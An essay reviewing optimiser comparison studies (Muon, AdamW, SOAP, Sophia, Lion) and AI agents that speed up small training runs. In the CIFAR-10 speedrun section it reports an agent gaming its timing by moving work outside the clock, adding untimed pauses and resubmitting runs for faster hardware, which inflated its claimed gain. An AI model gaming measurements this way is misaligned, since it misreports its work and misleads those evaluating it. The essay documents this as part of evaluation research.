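If the exponents differ, the speedup changes with scale in proportion to $C^{\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{AdamW}}-1}$. In Moonshot's fit, the exponents were 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, so the speedup falls by about 8% for every tenfold increase in computation. Between Moonshot's largest test model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. But the exponents are rounded, and the speedup at DeepSeek's scale would be 1.6 if the true difference between them is 0.001 instead of 0.002, or 1.1 if it is 0.003.

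*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) considers whether Muon changes the constant or the exponent of the scaling law. If it changes the exponent, forecasts based on AdamW runs will be wrong about how much a model trained with Muon gains from more computation.

### Eleven optimisers, tuned one setting at a time

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) asked why hardly any company used the many optimisers reported to be 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. They suspected that the baselines had been badly tuned and the tests were too small.

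Several papers used a weak AdamW baseline, with settings taken from the GPT-3 recipe, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model with about 100 million parameters. Wen's group found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. The papers that used this recipe include those on MARS and Cautious AdamW, two modified versions of AdamW, each with a claimed twofold speedup.

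The group compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on Llama-style transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Training lengths ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the amount of training text, then used it to estimate how much text AdamW would have needed to match another optimiser's loss. Their speedups therefore compare amounts of data.

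They tuned in three phases:

- **Every setting, on small models.** For AdamW there were eight settings, from the learning rate to the batch size. They tried all the values on a list for one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length.
- **Only the settings that change with scale.** For six further combinations with longer training, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between the first six. AdamW had four of these (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size) and Muon had one, the learning rate.
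- **Extrapolation to 1.2 billion parameters.** They fitted a formula to the best values from the first twelve combinations and used it to set the largest model. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at this size, with the shortest training length. The formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

In one of the AdamW searches, a longer warm-up and smaller batches lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263, even though the starting settings were already reasonable. By the formula above, that is equivalent to using about 24% more computation, which is close to the speedups in dispute.

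No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Those that treat each weight separately, as AdamW does, were less than 1.2 times as fast on average. The matrix-based ones (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion) were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, and reached 1.4 times only on the smallest.

The speedup grew with longer training but shrank with larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and NAdamW, which needs no matrix arithmetic, was about as fast as them. The lower loss also no longer led to better test results. After 193 billion tokens, Muon averaged 67.0% on ten tests and AdamW averaged 67.2%. Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs with Muon and AdamW, which predict that Muon would do slightly worse on a model with 7 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio.

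### Sophia, Lion and leads that disappear

Sophia, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by an estimate of the curvature for that weight, also had a claimed twofold speedup over AdamW. Its inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate using a program that, Wen and colleagues found, did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW needs a much lower learning rate on badly shuffled text, so the tuned value was right only for that program. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models of up to half a billion parameters.

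*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) reports worse results for Sophia. On the smallest model, Sophia diverged in long runs, even at lower learning rates. On a model with 720 million parameters, it could beat AdamW in runs of 8,000 steps but fell well behind in longer ones.

Lion has held up better, but mainly as a way to save memory. Wen's group found it at most 5% slower than AdamW, though the gap grew with model size. They also found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so giving both the same value puts one of them at a disadvantage. Semenov and colleagues got Lion to beat AdamW on a small model by using larger batches and a long warm-up, but it did poorly at 720 million parameters, even with still larger batches.

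The measured speedup also depends on when in training the optimisers are compared. Wen's group saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross several times while the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Some settings also lower the loss faster at first and then stall. The group therefore recommends comparing only finished runs and criticises Moonshot for comparing models partway through training.

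Boza found in the NanoGPT speedrun that Muon works better on separate query, key and value matrices. Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). Separate matrices gave a lower loss early in training, but after a trillion tokens the loss was identical whether or not the matrices were separated. A speedrun that ends after less than a billion tokens would show only the early lead.

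### Two careful studies with different winners

Semenov and colleagues, who trained about 2,900 models, published their comparison at about the same time as Wen's group but ranked the optimizers differently. At the largest size, 720 million parameters, the AdamW variants MARS and AdEMAMix clearly did best. Muon was behind both, even with Moonshot's weight decay, although it had beaten MARS in Wen's study.

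Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Both MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to reduce gradient noise, so they should do best with small batches.

This explanation works for AdEMAMix but not for MARS. In Semenov's experiments, MARS did badly with the smallest batches and improved a lot as batch size grew. Both optimizers also kept their lead at 720 million parameters, where the batches were a million tokens.

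A second explanation from Wen's group, the learning rate, seems better. They found that the best rates for their 520-million-parameter model were between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov's group used 0.001 to 0.002 on a somewhat larger one. Semenov's group also trained their smallest model at five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002. SOAP and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so they might have done better still at an even higher one. MARS did about equally well at all five. This suggests that a limit of 0.002 would make Muon and SOAP perform somewhat worse but would barely affect MARS.

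Tuning may also explain a disagreement over long training runs. In Wen's study, SOAP's lead over AdamW grew with more training, but in Semenov's it shrank, and on the 720-million-parameter model AdamW eventually overtook SOAP. Semenov's group mostly tuned their settings for training near the Chinchilla ratio and reused them for longer runs. When they retuned the smallest model for eight times as much text, SOAP and Muon closed part of their gap to AdEMAMix.

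Changing even the settings that both optimisers share can reverse a result. The original comparison of SOAP with AdamW used very little weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak, and a small extra penalty in the loss. Semenov's group raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak and dropped the penalty. With these settings, AdamW beat SOAP on a model with 583 million parameters and batches of 2 million tokens, even at the Chinchilla ratio.

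### Scaling Muon's settings by Muon's own rules

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the speedup shrank in earlier studies because the larger models had the wrong settings. Researchers usually choose a large model's settings with a scaling rule, and a rule that suits AdamW may not suit Muon.

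Under μP, AdamW's learning rate for the matrices inside the network has to fall in proportion to 1/width. Muon's can stay the same. The singular values of its step are all close to 1, so in a square matrix the step changes the layer's outputs by at most about $\eta$ times the size of the inputs, whatever the width. (For other shapes, the rate should be proportional to $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$, where $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of outputs and inputs.)

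Qiu's group found that the shrinkage from weight decay, $\eta\lambda$ per step, should fall as 1/width for all the optimisers they tested. With AdamW this happens by itself, because $\eta$ falls and $\lambda$ can stay at its usual value. With Muon $\eta$ doesn't fall, so $\lambda$ has to. Going from width 512 to 2,048 requires these changes:

| | Learning rate $\eta$ | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Shrinkage per step $\eta\lambda$ |
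|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | divided by 4 | unchanged | divided by 4 |
| Muon | unchanged | divided by 4 | divided by 4 |

Someone who leaves $\lambda$ alone, as is normal with AdamW, would give the wider Muon model four times too much weight decay.

They then trained models with the same widths and depths as Wen's, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned each optimiser's hyperparameters thoroughly on the smallest model and used a rule to set them for the larger ones. To check the rule, they doubled and halved the learning rate and the weight decay on the larger models, which never improved the result.

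With settings adjusted for model size, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. When the settings stayed the same, the speedup quickly vanished as models grew. When Muon's learning rate and weight decay both followed the rule for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

For SOAP and Shampoo, the group also had to split large matrices into blocks of a fixed size, as people already do to save computation. Otherwise, the best learning rates changed with model width.

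The experiment shows that bad scaling rules can make a constant speedup look like a shrinking one. It is less clear that this happened to Wen's group. On larger models, they retuned only Muon's learning rate and kept its weight decay the same, contrary to Qiu's rule. They did this because a single weight decay had stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in every case in the first tuning phase, which covered a doubling of width. A fall in speedup from 1.3 to 1.1 corresponds to a loss difference of more than 0.02, and their largest model is only 1.5 times as wide as the next largest. Weight decay alone therefore probably can't explain the whole fall, although an error in the extrapolated learning rate could have contributed.

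Qiu and colleagues may in turn have been slightly unfair to AdamW. They tuned each optimiser once on a small model, then scaled up only the learning rate and weight decay. Wen's group found that Muon needs only a new learning rate as scale changes, whereas AdamW's best warm-up and batch size change too. On the other hand, Qiu's batches had only about 130,000 tokens, and matrix-based optimisers usually gain from larger ones, so Qiu's group expects the 1.4-fold speedup to be a lower bound.

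Using 20 tokens per parameter isn't quite neutral either, because the best ratio depends on the optimiser. On their text, the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation was 9.6 tokens per parameter with Adam and 7.4 with Muon. Muon, the faster optimiser, therefore works best with a larger model and less text than Adam, and a comparison that fixes the ratio doesn't account for this.

### A constant speedup on mixture-of-experts models

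Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) removed weight decay in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*. A Muon step has a fixed size, so it turns a small weight matrix a lot and a large one only a little. Weights tend to grow during training, so the effective learning rate drifts, and weight decay limits this only indirectly. Their method, MuonMD, keeps each matrix at a fixed size. It also learns a separate scale factor for every row and column, so that the network can still make some signals stronger than others. On small models, the best learning rate for MuonMD barely changed as width grew.

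One study compared AdamW, Muon and MuonMD on mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters (1.2 to 6.7 billion in total), trained on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens. The fitted scaling exponents were nearly identical, at about 0.05 for all three optimizers. At a loss of 2.635, Muon was 1.55 times as fast as AdamW (interval 1.49 to 1.63) and MuonMD was 2.01 times as fast (1.94 to 2.11). For the largest model, the average score on five tests was 45.2% with AdamW, 47.6% with Muon and 48.7% with MuonMD.

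These results support Qiu's view that the speedup is constant, but they are less certain than the intervals suggest, because the intervals cover only the variation between runs and not any error in the settings. Hägele and colleagues tuned each optimiser on the smallest model, then used a published rule to choose settings for the larger AdamW and Muon models. They hadn't checked that rule for Muon or for their own networks. If better settings could have lowered AdamW's loss on the larger models by 0.5%, Muon's speedup would be 1.40 instead of 1.55. AdamW and Muon also trained with a warm-up while MuonMD didn't, and the group's tests on small models suggest that Muon doesn't need one.

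The range of computation is also too narrow to reveal much about the exponents. The largest run probably used less than a hundred times as much computation as the smallest. If the exponents differed by as little as Moonshot's, the speedup would change by at most 16% over that range, but by about a third between that range and DeepSeek's scale.

The group also measured throughput on ordinary transformers with 181 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Muon processed 5% to 6% fewer tokens per second than Adam. This slowdown hardly matters for a speedup of 1.55, but it would reduce Wen's 1.1 to about 1.04.

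### NVIDIA's models with up to 72 billion parameters

The largest comparison is also the one that says least about the size of the speedup. Khona and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. They trained another with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion. Muon's training loss was lower than AdamW's on both, but the group didn't convert the difference into a speedup. The test scores were mixed:

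| Score (%) | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Programming, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used batches of 50 million tokens and AdamW 25 million, so Muon took about half as many steps to get these results.

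Khona's group report that AdamW got worse when they doubled its batch size on the smaller model, whereas Muon handled batches two or three times as large. This is weak evidence about the optimisers, because the group didn't retune AdamW's $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ or $\epsilon$ for the larger batches, and Marek's group had shown that the best $\beta_2$ depends on the batch size. The comparison at equal batch size on the 30-billion-parameter model is fairer. There, Muon used AdamW's learning rate, with its steps scaled to match the size of AdamW's, as Moonshot had done, so separate tuning could only have helped Muon.

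Muon's success on NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model makes it less likely that its advantage over AdamW disappears above a few billion parameters. But it doesn't refute the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction was for ordinary models trained at the Chinchilla ratio, while NVIDIA's model was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and Wen's group had found that Muon's speedup grows with more training.

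Muon's advantage at an equal number of steps was also about as large with 15 billion parameters as with 1.3 billion in Li and colleagues' diffusion transformers.

NVIDIA's researchers found that SOAP's standard code became unstable when they trained with large batches. The code updates the axes for each layer only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the newest gradient when it does. With large batches, the gradients change so quickly early in training that the axes are soon out of date. This caused some temporary spikes in the loss of a model with 621 million parameters, and made training diverge in a model with 8 billion. Updating the axes at every step with the newest gradient fixed the problem, and a better way of estimating the two matrices used to compute the axes made training more stable still. The repaired version then had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the run. Someone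 who had tested only the standard code on both models would have wrongly concluded that SOAP's advantage disappears as models grow, when the failure came from how the code updated the axes.

### A gain that survives tuning and grows

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured how much of a reported gain comes from poor tuning. Xin compared two ways of applying weight decay within Muon, so the test doesn't compare Muon with AdamW. One keeps $\lambda$ constant, and the other, Muon-SW, lowers $\lambda$ along with the learning rate, so the decay weakens towards the end of training.

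When Muon-SW and the constant version used the same settings, Muon-SW was ahead by 0.035 bits per byte (the loss per byte of text, in bits), a speedup of 1.52. Both methods needed a much weaker decay than the shared setting, and the constant version needed an even weaker one than Muon-SW. After Xin tuned the learning rate and decay for each method, the gap shrank by more than 90%, to 0.0026 bits per byte, and the speedup fell to 1.03. The remaining gain seems to be real, since Muon-SW was better with all four seeds.

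Xin then repeated a simpler version of the test on larger models, tuning only the product $\eta\lambda$:

| Active parameters | Gap with shared settings | Gap after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The share of the gap that survived tuning doubled, partly because the shared setting was closer to optimal for the larger models, which shrank the gap before tuning. The gap after tuning grew by about 40%. This increase is based on three data points, with one seed each for the two larger models, and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin had tried. The models are also tiny, with the largest 80 times smaller than Wen's largest. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that a gain which mostly disappears with tuning must also shrink as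 models grow.

Extrapolation error also bears on the dispute between Wen's and Qiu's groups, since both chose the settings for their largest models by extrapolation. Xin extrapolated the best decay from the two smaller models to the largest and overshot by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for both constant decay and Muon-SW. The error raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte with constant decay and 0.0020 with Muon-SW, while the tuned methods differed by 0.0051.

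### Above these sizes

None of these studies measured a speedup near production scale. The next table gives estimates of the computation in each study's largest run, using the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations.

| Study | Operations in the largest run | How Muon got its settings there | Muon's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
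| Wen and colleagues | 1.4 × 10²¹ | Formula fitted to smaller models | about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 × 10²⁰ | Scaling rule, checked by doubling and halving | about 1.4 |
| Hägele and colleagues | at most 2 × 10²⁰ | Scaling rule | 1.55 |
| Khona and colleagues | 5 × 10²² | AdamW's learning rate, with matched step sizes | none given |

The three measured speedups come from runs at least 7,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's. Qiu's result, supported by Hägele's, gives good reason to think that the speedup doesn't have to shrink between 0.2 and 1.4 billion parameters. Beyond that, even the scaling rules are uncertain. Qiu's group tested its rules up to a width of 2,048 in runs of normal length, and up to 4,096, the width of NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model, only in very short runs. The group also cautions that another group's larger sweeps with Adam found that μP can set the learning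 rate considerably too high.

It is also unclear whether Muon's speedup is the right one to extrapolate. Wen's group found that SOAP overtook Muon on models of 130 and 300 million parameters when training lasted 16 times the Chinchilla length, and NVIDIA's fixed version of SOAP was also slightly ahead of Muon.

A big company could afford to measure the speedup directly at a larger size. Training NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model with AdamW and Muon, at three learning rates each, would take about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the computation DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

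## AI agents that speed up small training runs

Comparing optimisers properly takes thousands of nearly identical training runs, and AI agents now do some of this work. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next, sometimes for days. Small training tasks suit agents because each attempt takes little compute and produces a score. Several organisations therefore use these tasks to measure how well AI does AI research and to assess whether it could soon speed up its own development.

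### From a simple CNN to the CIFAR-10 record

MLAgentBench, a 2023 benchmark from Stanford, includes a task that requires an agent to improve a simple CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 10%. The improvement is measured against the starting program rather than a skilled person's result, so passing is weak evidence of research ability.

In a newer test, described in Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the record-holding program, which reaches 94% accuracy in 1.98 seconds on an A100. The program came from Hiverge, a company that builds AI agents for this kind of work. Each model had five attempts and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made no progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds by training first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then at 28 by 28, and finally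 at full size. The fast.ai team had used the same idea on ImageNet in 2018, but no public CIFAR-10 record had included it.

The real improvement was 7.6%, but Fable's own timings showed 22%. Fable had moved some of the work to before the clock started and added an untimed 60-second pause to let the GPU cool. In some attempts it also resubmitted the same program many times to try to get a faster machine. Fulcrum had to remove these tricks by hand and rerun the program 200 times. DAWNBench's loose rules had also rewarded lucky runs, but an agent with a large budget can search for loopholes far more persistently than most people would.

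### Beating a person who had 8 hours, or 40

RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation group METR released in 2024, compares agents with human experts on AI engineering problems. METR (2026) notes that agents did better than people with small budgets and worse with large ones.

Newer models have moved that crossover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. On optimisation problems, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat the 40-hour reference. But models still had low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

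Some of these tests involve very small training runs. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's internal test has the agent optimise a model on CPUs alone, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the timed NanoGPT speedrun, using one H100 for less than a day.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test for agents than beating someone who had 40 hours on a fresh problem, because dozens of people have already optimised its program. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce the speedrun's known records. In each of 19 tasks, agents received one record's program and had to find the next improvement. They often failed, even when given a description of that improvement.

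By March 2026, four of the contest's 77 records credited an AI agent together with a person. METR (2026) classified all 77 and judged these four real but fairly shallow. One agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. But most recent human records were not much deeper, so four cases don't show that agents have worse ideas.

### The price of one per cent

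To compare agents with people more directly, METR used interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates for other records to estimate that a person needs about 16 hours to cut training time by 1%. At $150 an hour, that costs roughly $2,500. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and GPUs to improve on the 78th record, which took 86 seconds. A model's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the model would achieve more than the person.

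| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after repeated testing | about 1% | about 1.5% |
| Share of the gain that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 50% | about 60% |
| Expenditure horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| Expenditure horizon if 1% costs people $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The horizon is unreliable because it depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, changing that cost tenfold changes the horizon 120-fold. The gain is more reliable. Up to $10,000 of agent work produced a gain of about 1.5%, which people would have produced for less than $4,000. The agents' set-up was wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of most bills, but METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the best gain much. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1,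 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs.

The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

### Ten thousand runs on the optimiser track

The NanoGPT track that counts steps is a purer test of optimiser research, because entrants can't change the network or the data. The reference version of Muon reaches the target loss in 3,500 steps. One leaderboard entry cut this by 7%, to 3,250 steps, just by tuning the baseline better. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the best public record when the company's agents began was 3,225 steps, only 25 fewer than the tuned baseline.

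Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on this track by two agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7. The agents could read the contest's public submissions and kept written notes of what they had tried.

| Stage | Codex, steps | Claude Code, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | 3,296 | 3,100 |
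| Codex continues after the agents exchange notes | 3,205 | |
| Only ideas that pass a novelty check | no improvement | no improvement |
| Both continue with all earlier notes | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Both continue after people set better records | 2,950 | 2,930 |

Claude Code finished 60 steps, or 2%, ahead of the best human result of 2,990 steps. Most of the agents' remaining improvement came from combining and tuning published ideas. They tried NorMuon, which rescales the rows of Muon's step after the Newton-Schulz iteration, and MuonEq, which rescales before it. Both final recipes relied on Contra-Muon, a variant published by a human contestant. Claude Code found it only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent, which then checked the new submissions. When the rules required original ideas, neither agent got any to work.

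The agents also sometimes tested a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, and so rejected it too early. This reverses the familiar mistake of tuning the new method more carefully than the baseline. Both agents dropped Shampoo and SOAP in the first stage, but their final recipes use SOAP for some matrices. They also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Claude Code did check, removing harmful components and retuning saved about 20 steps.

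People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or got stuck on one method. Claude Code spent about 22 hours of the first stage idle because it had stopped to ask for instructions.

The whole experiment took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. At 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, it used between 5 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²² operations, around a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training took. Small experiments therefore take very little of a large company's compute, but each run here was about ten million times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

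### The same track without human records

Prime Intellect later repeated the test with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from the tuned baseline, which needed 3,290 steps under the company's stricter check, while the best human claim had fallen to 2,600. A selection of the results:

| Model | Best result, steps | Share of the gap to the human result closed | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
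| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps when it could read human submissions. It also had much more time then, so the difference between its results with and without the submissions doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. Fable 5, a stronger model, achieved most of the improvement without looking them up. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. The techniques in their best runs all resembled published ones, which the models may have remembered from their training.

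Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how carefully they tested them. Weak models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a crash they had caused. Strong models repeated runs that gave borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

There was no sign of the cheating seen on CIFAR-10. To claim a record, an agent had to run a fixed script that trained the model eight times with seeds it couldn't choose. Records were measured in training steps, so an agent couldn't improve its result by manipulating a timer.

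### Where past efficiency gains came from

Fable 5's result is a 1.21-fold speedup, measured in training steps, on a model with 124 million parameters. Its value to a company depends on whether the speedup holds, shrinks or grows as models get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied this question for the main improvements in language-model training between 2012 and 2023. It measured each improvement's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which it reduces the computation needed for training.

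An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues put the total gain over that period at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's group removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Most gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding rough published estimates for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) raises the total to only about 76-fold. Because gains multiply, their shares of the total are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the tested changes account for about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or about 43% with the published estimates included.

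Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to improvements whose benefit grows with computation. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and fitted the loss $L$ to the computation $C$:

$$\text{transformer: } L = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad \text{LSTM: } L = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The two exponents differ, so the transformer's gain depends on scale. If $C$ is the computation spent on the LSTM, the gain grows as $C^{1-0.067/0.093} = C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in $C$. The measured gain was about 8 at an easy target loss and 29 at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical large run of 2023, with $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, gives a gain of 352 from switching to an early transformer.

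The other improvement of this kind is a better balance between model size and data. In 2022, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter replaced an influential 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. For a run of $10^{18}$ operations, Kaplan's formulas give about 50 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens, or 67 tokens per parameter. For $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, they give 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. Correcting the error makes little difference in small runs but gives a gain of 3.7 at the larger size.

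At that size, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total factor of about 3,360, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

By contrast, a transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same exponent as a modern one (0.089 and 0.093). If that small difference is real, the modern recipe's advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.6 between $10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ operations. SGD and Adam also had similar exponents. So small runs can be used to measure the value of many ordinary refinements quite well, and agents mostly make this kind of change on NanoGPT.

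The exact total is very uncertain because it relies on extrapolating to a run more than 10,000 times larger than the largest transformer run. Even with the curves held fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total falls to 485 if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study may understate the effect of scale, because other research found that the benefit of mixture-of-experts layers grows with computation too. It also cites an opposite case, in which filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

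The NanoGPT record provides a separate check, because its model size and target have stayed roughly fixed. METR cites two analyses, including Gundlach's own *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which estimate that the number of operations needed to reach the target has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. Ho's group had estimated a factor of 2.8 a year for language models in general. The periods differ, but Gundlach's account does predict slower progress at a fixed small size.

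### Can small experiments replace large ones?

This matters for forecasts in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates, even without more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a case in which better software provides more research labour, which produces still better software, while the computation available for experiments stays constant. Critics reply that extra researchers, human or artificial, help little if they have to wait for large experiments to finish.

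Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two simple formulas. Let $A$ be the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the computation used for training. The usual assumption is that capability equals $A \times T$, so doubling $A$ always raises capability as much as doubling $T$. In an extreme version of Gundlach's account, capability is $\min(A,T)\times T$. With $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000 under both formulas. Raising $A$ again to 200 doubles capability to 20,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 10,000 under the second, because there is too little computation to make use of the better algorithm.

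The case for rapid progress without more chips requires that gains found in small experiments hold at the largest size the company can already train, or are at least predictable from a trend. It also requires that enough improvements that work at that size remain undiscovered. The bottleneck argument requires that large runs are expensive, that the important gains are invisible or unpredictable in small runs, and that researchers can't find good substitutes that need less computation.

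History only partly supports the bottleneck argument. Past improvements may have favoured large scale because companies were adding computation quickly and looked for methods that would use it. With fixed computation, they might have looked for and found different methods. Forethought also notes that scale dependence makes the past a poor guide in both directions. Progress at constant computation was slower than people thought, but today's much larger supply may allow new kinds of improvement that nobody has found yet.

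Data on how companies do research don't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computation went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. The estimate doesn't show how large each experiment was. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental computation, but their results were inconclusive. It is unclear whether experiments need more computation as the final models get larger.

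The same uncertainty affects forecasts of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the recent figure at 9% or less, because Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup, probably an overestimate, while the index rose by 16 points ($1.09^{16} \approx 4$). But the 15% threshold relies on the first formula, so it could be wrong if algorithms need more computation to be useful.

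Gundlach's experiments are also the best evidence that small runs can reveal an improvement that grows with scale. The final set took three days on eight V100 GPUs, and the transformer's advantage was already visible as a steeper slope. An agent could look for such slopes with little compute by testing each idea at several sizes. However, the researchers already knew which comparison would matter, and even a modest error in the slope leads to a large error in the prediction at production scale. People drew wrong conclusions about large models from Kaplan's rule, which was also a trend fitted to small ones.

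Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental computation, using AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. If some teams also had a limit on the size of any single run, the results would show how much a company loses by experimenting only on small models.
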